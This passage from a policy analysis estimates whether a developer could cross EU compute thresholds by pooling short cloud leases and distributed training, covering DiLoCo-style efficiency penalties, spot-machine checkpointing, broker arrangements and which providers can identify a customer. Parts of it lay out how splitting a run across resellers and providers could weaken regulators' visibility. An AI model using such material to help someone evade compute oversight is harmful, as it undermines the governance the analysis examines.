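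Covenant roughly matches Llama-2-70B with a little over half the compute. This may reflect better data rather than the distributed method, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since become much better at selecting training data. Lidin and colleagues attribute their lower scores on some tests to differences in data and training recipe, which could equally explain the higher scores. The comparison does rule out a large hidden loss of efficiency from the method at this scale, because a run that had wasted most of its compute could hardly have come this close.

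Training over the internet does not always succeed. Psyche Consilience, another internet run that Lidin and colleagues tested, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. It used a different optimiser. The Covenant team also had to intervene during training. They extended the schedule because fewer participants joined than planned, and they reduced the outer optimiser's step size when progress stalled late in the run.

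Covenant was harder in one respect than a pooled run would be, because its organisers had to guard against strangers submitting copied or useless updates. A single customer who controls every replica could omit those safeguards.

### What separation costs

To get from these runs to the legal thresholds, Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much of the chips' work distributed training wastes. It starts with the number of operations that the chips perform for training, and applies two corrections:

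$$C_{\text{local}} = C_{\text{throughput}} \times \eta, \qquad C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{local}} \times \chi$$

The first result, C_local, is the amount of compute that would have achieved the same training in a single cluster. The second, C_quality, also allows for a poor choice of model size. It is the compute that a well-designed central run would need to produce an equally good model. The factor η is itself a product of up to four penalties:

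$$\eta = \eta_H \times \eta_{\text{comp}} \times \eta_{\text{rep}} \times \eta_{\text{act}}$$

| Factor | Source of the loss | Size in the model |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Replicas drift apart during local steps | 2–10% lost |
| η_comp | Compressed updates are inexact | 1% lost at 150-fold compression |
| η_rep | Replicas learn from different data and pull in different directions | 10–85% lost |
| η_act | Sites that share one copy of the model must compress the partial results they exchange | Applies only if a copy spans several sites |
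| χ | The model is too small for the amount of training | Up to 79% lost at 10^26 FLOP |

Local steps and compression cause small losses, but having many replicas causes a larger one. Rahman illustrates this with a landscape in which lower ground means a better model. Two replicas descend into parallel valleys, and the average of their positions lies on the hill between them. In related measurements, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different replicas were almost at right angles to each other. When M equally large changes are at right angles, their average is smaller than each of them by a factor of √M, so much of the movement cancels out. Averaging the sizes and directions of the changes separately recovered some of the loss, particularly with 16 replicas. The penalty also shrinks as models grow, according to Rahman's reading of the study by Charles and colleagues.

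The χ penalty arises because every replica must hold a complete copy of the model in memory, so small sites can only train small models. A developer with a lot of compute but a small model can only train it on more text, which has diminishing returns. Rahman measures this loss against the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding on how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Rahman acknowledges that the penalty is too harsh for moderate overtraining, which developers often do on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run.

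Several sites can avoid the memory limit by splitting one copy of the model between them, with each site holding some of the layers. They must then exchange partial results (activations) during every training step. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the activations up to 100-fold. The approach suits big models because widening a model increases computation faster than it increases traffic between sites. In Rahman's simulator, it becomes worthwhile only for the largest runs.

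Rahman applies the model to a demanding case: the developer can use only small sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents on home-grade internet, and has up to two years. At purchase rather than rental prices, a run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster would need about $31 million of hardware, and one equivalent to 10^26 FLOP about $3.8 billion. The hardware for the larger run costs more than 120 times as much, for ten times the training, because the penalties grow with the number of replicas. The larger run would yield a model only as good as a well-designed centralized run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could produce, which is the amount of compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

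These targets are for C_local, but the laws' thresholds apply to operations actually performed. In Rahman's $31 million case, η is about 0.37, so the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match a centralized run of 10^25. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, that takes about 19 million GPU-hours, compared with 7 million for the centralized run. A developer who distributes a run this way therefore reaches the EU threshold well before the model is as good as the centralized run would make it, and generates more than twice as much usage that could be recorded.

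These figures are less reliable at larger scales. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The results for larger runs extrapolate 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of replicas. Covenant is one check from outside that range, and it did somewhat better than the simulator had predicted. Rahman originally assumed only 16-fold compression. Some other assumptions favour the developer, notably an unlimited supply of good training text and replicas that all finish their work at the same moment. The conclusion that distributed training can exceed 10^25 FLOP seems fairly safe, since it requires only a 20-fold increase over what people have already done, but the 10^26 figure is closer to an educated guess.

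### Rented blocks instead of small sites

Both of the conditions that make Rahman's case demanding would be milder for a pool of cloud capacity. The links would be faster. In the simulator, raising the link speed alone from 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s cuts the hardware cost of the 10^25 run by more than half, to $12.9 million, because the replicas can synchronise more often. Google's four-region test used even faster links.

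The blocks would also be larger, which shrinks the two biggest penalties. A developer who rents several hundred chips at each of ten providers needs only ten replicas, whereas Rahman's larger runs need hundreds or thousands, and each block has enough memory for a full-sized model. Rahman says costs rise much more gently at large scale if the developer can use larger sites, but gives no figure.

Epoch AI offers a rough estimate of how much extra compute is needed to train across many replicas. Drawing on the study by Charles and colleagues, it treats going from one replica to eight as equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by another 1.5, then 10,000 replicas need about six times as much compute, and ten replicas need about 1.6 times as much. A pooled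 run with ten replicas would then take about 11 million H100 GPU-hours, instead of 7 million, to match the quality of a central 10^25 run. Even that may be too pessimistic, since Google's decoupled version showed no clear loss with eight replicas at up to 9 billion parameters.

The largest blocks are entire data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a training run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It predicts that developers will expand individual data centres to several gigawatts before they spread a run this widely. A developer would build such a system to get enough electricity, and it would be impossible to overlook.

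Each block in a pooled run still has to be a cluster of closely connected chips. Covenant's participants needed eight top-end chips in one place to hold a single copy of a 72.7-billion-parameter model, and a frontier model would need many more, with fast connections among them. Single machines that a broker acquired separately would be of little use unless they were close enough together to work as a group.

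Pretraining is the hardest phase to distribute. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, and most of that work can consist of generating attempts at problems, which machines can do almost independently. Prime Intellect collected such attempts from more than 800 machines for its INTELLECT-2 model, and Epoch AI reports that generating them took four times as much compute as the training itself. The European Commission's guidelines count this work too, so part of a modern model's legal compute total can come from machines that barely need to communicate. A regulator who looks only for tightly synchronised training would miss that part.

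### Could anyone gather enough chips?

Epoch AI reaches a more sceptical conclusion than Rahman, although the two largely agree about the engineering. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible and does not expect bandwidth to limit it soon, but doubts that the groups now training models over the internet can get enough chips.

The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or roughly 20 times a year, while compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. In December 2025 the largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier ones. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that decentralised developers will gather that much compute this decade.

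It uses two earlier projects to judge how large a voluntary network might become. Folding@home, in which members of the public lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, a network would complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The world's total stock of AI chips was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of it.

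Legal thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so EU regulators have less time than the comparison with the frontier suggests. Even a network the size of Folding@home would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant's size in March 2026, the largest would reach 10^25 FLOP around March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of 2027. This simply extends a trend that began from almost nothing, and Covenant was no larger than the range Epoch AI had already recorded in December 2025.

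Epoch AI's doubts also apply mainly to volunteers and small companies that have to persuade others to contribute, not to a customer with enough money to rent the chips. Epoch AI expects the richest developers to avoid internet training because they can build more efficient data centres. Rahman likewise finds the extra cost unattractive at present, but thinks developers might accept it if regulation became a serious obstacle. Bandwidth and algorithms look adequate for a pooled run near 10^25 FLOP, but keeping the rented blocks may be the harder requirement. Covenant's organisers could replace a participant who left, while a paying customer who lost a block would have to find another of the right size on the market.

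## Can capacity that comes and goes carry a run for months?

A customer can train on short leases one after another, saving the state of the run when one lease ends and loading it onto the chips of the next. It can also hold several leases at once, with replicas joining and leaving while the others continue to train. Using leases in sequence requires one large block of chips at a time, and the run stops whenever the next block is late. Parallel leases can be smaller, and the run continues as long as enough of them overlap.

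### Saving a run and moving it

Engineers call the saved state a checkpoint. It has to include more than the model's parameters, because the AdamW optimiser also keeps two running averages for each parameter and uses them to set the size of its steps. *Varuna* (Athlur, Saran and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for parameters and optimiser state at up to 16 bytes per parameter. At that size, the checkpoint for a model with 100 billion parameters could reach 1.6 terabytes, eight times the size of its weights alone at 16 bits.

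Strati, Elvinger and colleagues (2024), in *ML Training with Cloud GPU Shortages*, measured transfer speeds between pairs of Google Cloud machines and listed the charges for moving data. For a checkpoint of 1.6 terabytes, their figures imply the following:

| Route | Speed (GB per second) | Price per GB | Time | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one zone | 1.45 | Free | 18 minutes | None |
| Between zones in one US region | 1.42 | $0.01 | 19 minutes | $16 |
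| Between US regions | 0.63 | $0.02 | 42 minutes | $32 |
| Between the US and Europe | 0.18 | $0.05 | 2.5 hours | $80 |

These times are for one pair of machines, and a large cluster could finish much sooner by splitting the checkpoint among many pairs. But every route in the table stays inside one company's network, and a transfer to a competitor might be slower and more expensive. Moving the checkpoint would cost $256 at $0.16 per gigabyte, the highest price that Strati and colleagues mention.

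Suppose a customer did a 90-day run at the EU threshold on 13 weekly leases, each covering all 3,250 H100s, and moved to a different US region with each new lease. At the speed in the table, the 12 transfers would take about eight hours, or 0.4% of the run. Starting and testing each new cluster could well take longer than the transfer, but even three hours per hand-over would add less than 2%. If the new chips sit idle during a 42-minute transfer, the customer wastes about 2,300 GPU-hours, which costs far more than the $32 data charge but is trivial for a run of 7 million GPU-hours.

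Finding the next block is harder. Each lease has to supply the whole cluster, with fast links between the chips. One week without chips delays the run as much as 240 of these transfers.

### How often to save

A customer with a fixed lease can save the run's progress just before the lease ends and lose no work. But a spot instance has no fixed end date, and hardware can fail without notice. The software therefore has to save regularly, and after an interruption it repeats whatever it did since the last save. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time away from training.

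The standard formula for the best interval, which J. W. Young published in 1974, is:

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Here T is the training time between saves, δ is the time each save takes, and M is the average time between interruptions. Saving uses a share δ/T of the time. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so the run loses T/2 of work every M, a share of T/(2M). The total loss is about δ/T + T/(2M), which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The minimum is about √(2δ/M), plus the share of time spent restarting after interruptions.

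The formula works only if interruptions are much rarer than saves. It also assumes that training pauses during a save. Many systems avoid most of that pause by copying the state to ordinary memory and writing it to storage in the background.

### One interruption every 86 seconds

In a pool of 1,000 spot machines that each last 24 hours on average, one disappears about every 86 seconds. If all the machines train in lockstep, each loss stops the entire run, and another machine will probably disappear before the software has finished restarting.

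If the same pool is divided into 50 independent replicas of 20 machines each, it still loses a machine every 86 seconds. But each replica loses one only about every 72 minutes, and the other 49 keep running when it does.

While training Llama 3.1 on a dedicated cluster of 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them hardware failures. That is about one every three hours across the cluster. With eight chips to a machine, it is one interruption per machine every 264 days, whereas the spot machines in the example last one day.

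The table applies Young's formula to all three cases, assuming that a save takes 30 seconds and a restart takes five minutes.

| | Time between interruptions | Best interval between saves | Time lost, including restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 cluster | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 10% |
| One replica of 20 spot machines | 72 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 19% |
| 1,000 spot machines in lockstep | 86 seconds | Formula breaks down | Almost everything |

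Independent replicas therefore make the run possible but inefficient. The customer would still use about 1,000 machine leases a day. A bigger model needs more machines per replica, so each replica fails more often.

### Tests on spot machines

Thorpe, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recorded in *Bamboo* how often Amazon takes back spot machines. They kept a request open for 48 machines for a day and lost between 0 and 16 per hour, averaging 8–12% per hour. At 10% per hour, a machine lasts about ten hours, so the pool in the example above would lose one every 36 seconds.

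Real losses also tend to come in groups. In one day-long Amazon trace, machines disappeared at 127 moments. At 120 of these, all the lost machines were in the same availability zone, a part of a cloud region with its own stock of machines. A run with each replica in a different zone would therefore usually lose machines from only one replica at a time. However, replacements were slow to arrive. During one test, the customer requested 48 machines but had only 26 on average.

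Ordinary checkpointing worked poorly under these conditions. Thorpe and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on 64 spot machines, using software that saved continuously in the background. Only 23% of the time produced lasting progress, and the rest went to restarts and repeated work. Faster saving would not have helped much, because the software had to divide the model among a different set of machines each time some were lost.

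Most early spot-training systems used pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. This requires little bandwidth, but losing one machine breaks the pipeline.

When machines leave or arrive, Varuna, a Microsoft system, rearranges the chain into a new number of stages and parallel pipelines to fit the machines available, then resumes from the latest checkpoint. Athlur and colleagues ran it on up to 300 Nvidia V100 chips, all in spot machines in one Azure region with ordinary 10 Gbit/s networking. On an 8.3-billion-parameter model, each chip processed text 17% faster than chips running Nvidia's Megatron software in a dedicated cluster that cost about five times as much. Much of that advantage came from Varuna's more efficient software, which ran even faster on the dedicated cluster. The team also measured training speed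 for a 200-billion-parameter model on 102 chips, but did not train it to completion.

Bamboo instead has each machine store its neighbour's layers as well as its own and use idle moments to repeat part of the neighbour's computation, so it can take over if the neighbour disappears. This requires 1.5 times as many machines per pipeline. It fails if two adjacent machines disappear together, so the software places neighbours in different zones. In the GPT-2 test, Bamboo raised the share of time spent on useful work from 23% to 84%.

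Thorpe and colleagues also replayed parts of the Amazon record while training BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters:

| | Samples per second | Cost per hour | Samples per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular machines | 108 | $97.92 | 3,970 |
| Bamboo, losing 10% of machines per hour | 99 | $42.23 | 8,430 |
| Bamboo, losing 16% per hour | 84 | $40.39 | 7,460 |
| Bamboo, losing 33% per hour | 61 | $36.72 | 5,940 |

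Bamboo processed 2.5 times as many samples per second as Varuna at the 10% rate, and Varuna hung at 33%. Varuna used fewer machines because it keeps no spares, so Bamboo's advantage per dollar was smaller, at about 1.7 times.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaces fixed chains of machines with a route that software picks for each small batch of text. Several machines hold each stage, a group of the model's layers, so if one disappears, its batch goes to another in the same stage. Machines can also move from a stage with plenty of machines to one that has lost too many, after downloading the new stage's parameters and optimiser state. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one machine.

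They used this system to train a language model on spot machines with T4 chips, which are much weaker than an H100, and less than 200 Mbit/s of bandwidth. The model had one billion parameters but reused its layers, so training it took about as much computation as training a 13-billion-parameter model but required sending far fewer gradients. *Oobleck* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) handles broken chains differently, using pipeline templates to reorganise the machines after a failure.

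### Replicas that fail separately

Decoupled DiLoCo limits the effect of a failure to a single replica. Google's researchers tested this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by simulating clusters far bigger than any they had. They assumed each chip would fail once a year on average and measured goodput, the share of cluster time spent on useful training steps.

| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
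|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 210 seconds | 105 seconds | 26 seconds | 13 seconds |
| One synchronous run, fixed size | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| One synchronous run that can shrink and grow | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 decoupled replicas | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 decoupled replicas | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, a job that would take 90 days without failures would take about 102 days with eight decoupled replicas and 155 days as a synchronous run that can change size. In general, a run with eight replicas has about the same goodput as a synchronous run on an eighth of the chips.

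The failures did not noticeably harm the model. Google's team repeated its trillion-token test of the 5-billion-parameter model while removing computing power to match the simulated failures. With eight replicas and failures every 26 seconds, the average score was unchanged on text tasks and 0.2 points lower on image tasks. The failures did not noticeably harm a smaller mixture-of-experts model either. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, however, using 16 replicas instead of eight reduced lost time but slightly lowered scores.

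These goodput figures are probably too optimistic for a pool of spot machines. The time between failures in the 86-second example falls between those of the simulated clusters with 300,000 and 600,000 chips, but each simulated failure removed only a tiny part of a huge replica, which reorganised in tens of seconds. A replica of 20 machines that loses one loses 5% of its chips and may no longer have enough memory for the model.

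Another experiment in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* resembles rented capacity more closely. It started with four permanent replicas and added others temporarily, as if spare chips became available at night. The extra replicas were present for half of the total computation. Training took 25% less time when the additions doubled the number of replicas, and 38% less when they quadrupled it. An ordinary synchronous run took 2% longer with double the replicas, because it had to stop and reorganise at each change. The model's quality stayed about the same, but it had only 2 billion parameters.

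A replica that joins late, or returns after a long absence, copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy replica. Meanwhile, it stores the updates it receives from the synchroniser and applies them when the copy is complete. With the settings in Google's tests, this causes no delay as long as the network can send one copy of the weights in less than six training steps. For a 100-billion-parameter model with a step every 33 seconds, that requires a connection of about 8 Gbit/s, more than the 2–5 Gbit/s in Google's four-region test. But a customer could tolerate some delay if replicas rarely joined.

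The synchroniser has to stay available. Google's team considered the processors it ran on very stable and had it coordinate regular checkpoints of the whole system. A pooled run of this kind therefore needs some permanent capacity, but very little of it has to be AI chips.

### What distance adds to the bill

Strati and colleagues used a simulator to study how much training slows down when its machines are in different places. The simulator's estimates came within 10% of measured speeds. The study covers conventional training, in which machines exchange data at every step, on regular machines that stay available throughout the run.

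One data-parallel experiment compared 32 A100 chips spread over several locations with a smaller number in one zone. Using two zones in the same region was always worthwhile. With the chips spread across US regions, two image models trained faster than on half as many chips in one zone, but a third, with more parameters relative to its computation, trained more slowly. Spreading the chips between the US and Europe badly slowed all three.

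Pipeline parallelism was much less sensitive to distance. A 30-billion-parameter language model split over 25 chips trained at almost the same speed even across continents, because neighbouring stages exchange only small intermediate results. Data charges still raised the total cost by up to 4% across zones, 25% across regions and 42% across continents. Strati and colleagues therefore recommend keeping data-parallel traffic within a region and splitting the pipeline across regions.

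That advice suits stable machines better than temporary ones. If a pipeline spans three regions, losing the machines in any one of them stops it. Keeping a complete replica at each site avoids this.

Low-communication training can also remove most of the data charges. Suppose ten replicas of a 100-billion-parameter model exchange full 16-bit updates through a central synchroniser every 30 steps. Over 235,000 steps, they would move about 31 million gigabytes, which would cost about $630,000 at $0.02 per gigabyte or $5 million at $0.16. The higher figure would be a large addition to a run that Jack Clark's estimate would put at under $10 million. Compressing the updates 100-fold would cut the charges to between $6,300 and $50,000.

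### What interruptions cost

Interruptions slow a run more than they raise its cost, because a customer stops paying for a machine when the provider takes it back. Thorpe and colleagues simulated BERT training while varying the hourly chance of losing each machine from 1% to 50%. From the lowest rate to the highest, training speed fell by 54%, but the number of samples per dollar fell by only 24%.

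Spot discounts can offset a lot of inefficiency. The machines in the Bamboo tests cost 30% of the regular price, so they saved money if more than about 30% of the paid time was useful. With simple checkpointing, only 23% was useful, so it would have cost more than renting regular machines. A developer who wants many short leases for some reason other than price might accept that, but a 90-day run would take more than a year.

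If each site runs whole replicas of the model and lost machines are replaced promptly, a slowdown of 10–20% seems a reasonable guess. But the evidence comes from tests far below the legal thresholds. Varuna's tests with 20 billion parameters used 294 chips, which would have needed about 43 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Bamboo's largest test model was GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. Google's experiments used at most thousands of real chips, and the failures were simulated. None of these teams trained a frontier-sized model while several cloud companies took back machines whenever they chose.

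The guess also depends on interrupted replicas getting new chips quickly. If every replica spends one day in four waiting for a new block of chips, a 90-day run takes 120 days, no matter how well the software handles interruptions.

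## How much capacity could a broker assemble?

In late 2026 a customer with about $30 million could plausibly rent enough chips on short leases for a 10^25 FLOP run, although finding them might take months. A 10^26 run needs ten times as much capacity, and cloud companies rent out blocks of that size mainly on four- or five-year contracts. A broker can shorten the search, but it cannot add chips to the market. It may have a larger effect on whether cloud companies know who the customer is.

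### Who stands between the owner and the user

A reseller signs a contract with the user in its own name. SF Compute, a San Francisco firm, works roughly this way. It builds and runs clusters for outside investors, who own the hardware, and its leases let customers sublet what they don't need. Its contracts range from one machine for an hour to thousands of machines for several years.

Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), customers pay in advance, need permission to resell, and may not give third parties access to the marketplace. Anyone who buys resold time should therefore have an account too, which would let the company trace each lease to its final account holder. The company may monitor usage to investigate fraud or comply with the law, but it gives no warranty about who its customers are.

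Resale also happens on a much larger scale. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from early 2026, the biggest general-purpose clouds (hyperscalers) often rent whole clusters from newer firms that specialise in AI chips (neoclouds) and resell the computing time to an AI developer. A neocloud can borrow more cheaply when a hyperscaler has promised to pay the rent. SemiAnalysis had also heard of ordinary customers dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

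Vast.ai is a marketplace that connects buyers with independent hosts, who install and maintain their own machines. In their review, *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that customers can see which country a machine is in but not which company runs it. Customers can pay by card or cryptocurrency. The reviewers considered the service suitable mainly for individual developers and hobbyists, with multi-machine clusters available only on request.

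Nvidia's matching service hides both parties' names at first, so that buyers choose based on technical specifications. Once a provider accepts a request, the two parties learn each other's names and sign a contract directly. Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* require them to report the capacity, start date and duration to Nvidia. That gives Nvidia a record of contracts at many providers, although the terms don't make clear whether it could always tell that two contracts belonged to the same customer.

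Other intermediaries supply software that places work on several clouds. With dstack, users can connect their existing cloud accounts, in which case each cloud company has its own customer record. They can also buy credits from dstack and run on machines from upstream providers, which may then see only dstack as the customer. Prime Intellect, the company behind the INTELLECT models, combines a marketplace with this kind of software. Nebius, one of its suppliers, describes it in *Prime Intellect* as collecting cloud GPUs from around the world on a single platform.

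In an open network, such as the one that trained Covenant-72B, contributors supply chips and nobody needs to sign a lease with the model's developer. Contributors may own the chips or rent them from a cloud company that knows nothing about the project.

| Arrangement | Who signs with the user | Who takes payment | Who runs the machine | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF Compute | SF Compute | SF Compute | SF Compute | SF Compute |
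| Hyperscaler reselling a neocloud's cluster | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Usually the neocloud | Hyperscaler, perhaps also the neocloud |
| Vast.ai | The host, through the platform | Vast.ai | The host | Vast.ai |
| Nvidia's matching service | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| dstack with the user's own accounts | Each cloud provider | Each cloud provider | Each cloud provider | Each provider, for its own part |
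| dstack with prepaid credits | dstack | dstack | Upstream providers | dstack |
| Open network | Often nobody | Depends on the network | Contributors | Possibly nobody |

Some of these entries are inferences from how the services work. The last column is optimistic because a firm can identify the person or company that opened the account, but the account holder may be buying for somebody else.

### The largest blocks on offer

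SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. Leases under three months, including on-demand and spot machines, are often the capacity left over after longer contracts. Most rental volume goes through contracts of at least six months, and large neoclouds prefer a year or more. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts, which cover clusters of about 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and sometimes more. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts the largest contracts at roughly 100,000 chips.

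Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes unusually exact limits for short reservations. AWS (2026) said customers in its US government regions could reserve 1 to 64 machines for up to six months, booking up to eight weeks ahead. A customer can hold up to 256 machines across several reservations, according to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. With eight H100s per machine, that is 2,048 chips.

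| Offer | Largest stated size | Lease length |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, self-service | 512 chips | On demand |
| AWS, one reservation | 64 machines (512 H100s) | 1–182 days |
| AWS, several reservations | 256 machines (2,048 H100s) | 1–182 days |
| SF Compute | "Thousands of nodes", usually eight chips each | One hour to several years |
| Long-term contracts with neoclouds | 24,000–48,000 GB300s, sometimes more | 4–5 years |

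The Prime Intellect figure comes from the company's advertisement *Turn your gpu capex into opex*. Its set-up guide describes clusters of 16 to 64 or more H100s, so 512 may not always be available.

A 90-day run at the EU threshold needs about 3,250 H100s, or seven blocks of 512. A 10^26 run needs 64 such blocks. Spreading the smaller run over AWS's maximum of 182 days reduces the requirement to about 1,600 chips, which is within the limit for one customer. Reserving 2,048 H100s for the full 182 days would supply 8.9 million GPU-hours, more than the 7 million the run requires. On paper, a developer could therefore pass the EU threshold on short reservations from one provider, without a broker or pooling, though that provider's records would show the whole run.

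Newer chips make the blocks smaller still. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in export controls, of about 15,800, and a B200 has 36,000, according to National Law Review. If training software used both chips equally efficiently, about 1,430 B200s could do the work of those 3,250 H100s.

### Finding chips to rent

A published limit does not guarantee that the chips are available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. On-demand capacity had run out for every type of chip, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. Contrary Research reports an anecdotal estimate from compute brokers that demand exceeded supply by 50 to 1.

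*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) confirmed that chips were available in November for 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These percentages don't show whether a customer could have found 3,250 chips, because a listing might represent one machine or hundreds, and the availability of many other listings was unknown.

Chinese rental quotations give some idea of ordinary lot sizes. In October 2026 a Beijing buyer wanted 16 to 32 H100 machines at 88,000 yuan each per month (Shanghai Metals Market, *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*). At eight chips per machine, 32 machines would supply 8% of the compute needed for a 90-day training run at the EU threshold.

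Replacing a lost block would be especially hard. Some cloud companies keep spare machines, but intend them for repairs. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that leading providers with shared clusters of more than 4,000 chips hold back 2–6% of their machines. In a 4,000-chip cluster, that is 80 to 240 chips, too few to replace a block of 512. AWS users also told Nanos and colleagues that tuning the network connections could take engineers weeks or months. That delay would use up much of a three-month lease, but only a small part of a three-year one.

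Short leases have legitimate uses, and a long series of them is not suspicious in itself. SF Compute gives the example of a customer that buys another month of capacity every month to keep six months reserved. SF Compute's customers recover an average of 25% of their spending by reselling idle time, which also puts a steady supply of short leases back on the market.

### What the runs would cost

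The table prices the GPU-hours that each run needs in a single efficient cluster.

| Way of renting H100s | Price per GPU-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, November 2026 (estimate) | $2.11 | $15 million | $148 million |
| One-year contract, May 2026 | $2.65 | $19 million | $186 million |
| Reserved, November 2026 median | $3.26 | $23 million | $228 million |
| On demand, November 2026 median | $3.92 | $27 million | $274 million |
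| AWS short reservation in the US, July 2026 | $5.19 | $36 million | $363 million |

The one-year price comes from Measured AI, the AWS price from Converge Digest, and the others from Sarı. The spot price is an estimate, made by applying Sarı's median discount for a group of older chips (46.2%) to the on-demand H100 price. AWS had planned another price update for October, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, so the July rate may be out of date. Only customers who keep the chips for the whole year get the one-year price, which means keeping about 800 H100s for the smaller run and 8,000 for the larger one.

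All of these prices are well above the $7–10 million that Jack Clark estimated for a 10^25 run. Rents had been rising. SemiAnalysis recorded an increase in the one-year H100 price from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

B200s cost about twice as much per hour but do more than twice the work, so a 10^25 run on them would cost about $25 million on demand.

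Pooling would add to these bills. Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies that a run with ten replicas would need 11 million GPU-hours, which would cost $43 million at the median on-demand price. The run would cross the EU threshold earlier, when the customer had spent about $27 million. Storage, data transfer and idle time would cost extra.

A leading AI company could easily afford these sums, and a well-funded start-up could manage them. The cost of a 10^25 run would therefore exclude most people, but not every company that currently escapes a regulator's attention. A 10^26 run would cost several hundred million dollars, which few organisations can spend on one model. The customer would also need to find tens of thousands of chips in a market where 64 have sometimes been hard to get.

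### Would a large buyer stand out?

In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* drew on the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz to argue that distributed training posed little immediate difficulty for governments. It said that only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. Cloud companies knew which customers rented large amounts of compute from them, and a government information-sharing programme could catch a customer who split a run among several providers.

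The number of sellers has grown since then, or at least analysts have found more of them. The first edition of SemiAnalysis's ratings had an initial list of 131 companies, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. By November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209. In July 2026, viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), based on a commercial directory, counted 588 operators, of which 339 listed H100s and 191 listed B200s.

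Many of these operators do not own what they sell. viabandwidth classifies 76 of them as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, and could not classify another 105. It also claims that 431 operators sell capacity located elsewhere, but that figure seems too high, because it includes 218 companies that viabandwidth lists as running their own infrastructure but that have not passed its network checks.

A minority of sellers probably holds most of the chips. In November 2025 Nanos, Nishball and Shen rated 84 providers and estimated that these covered 95% of the market by volume, which leaves about 5% for the other 125 companies they were tracking. There seems to be no public count of providers with thousands of advanced chips. viabandwidth does not attempt one because, it says, a directory cannot verify chip inventories.

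The argument in Transformer still looks sound for a run at the frontier. It started from a forecast of training runs that would need five gigawatts by 2030, and only a handful of companies could host a run of about that size. The argument is weaker for a run at the EU threshold, which a customer could complete on a few thousand H100s. Many more than a dozen companies might have that capacity, and the number is likely to rise as chips get faster while the threshold stays the same.

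Resale also weakens the argument. It adds sellers without adding owners, so a government could still account for most of the chips by watching a fairly short list of companies. But an owner's largest customer may be a reseller with hundreds of customers of its own. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips, neither the owner nor a government can tell from that alone whether one developer used them all. The information-sharing programme that Transformer describes would have to include resellers as well, and the article presents it as something governments could set up, not as an existing safeguard.

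The shortage probably makes large buyers more conspicuous for now. Someone looking for several thousand chips on short leases in early 2026 would have had to contact many providers, and their salespeople would have noticed. This helps a regulator only if a salesperson reports it. The shortage may also end. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies had plenty of chips to rent until late 2025 and competed to keep them in use.

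### What has already happened

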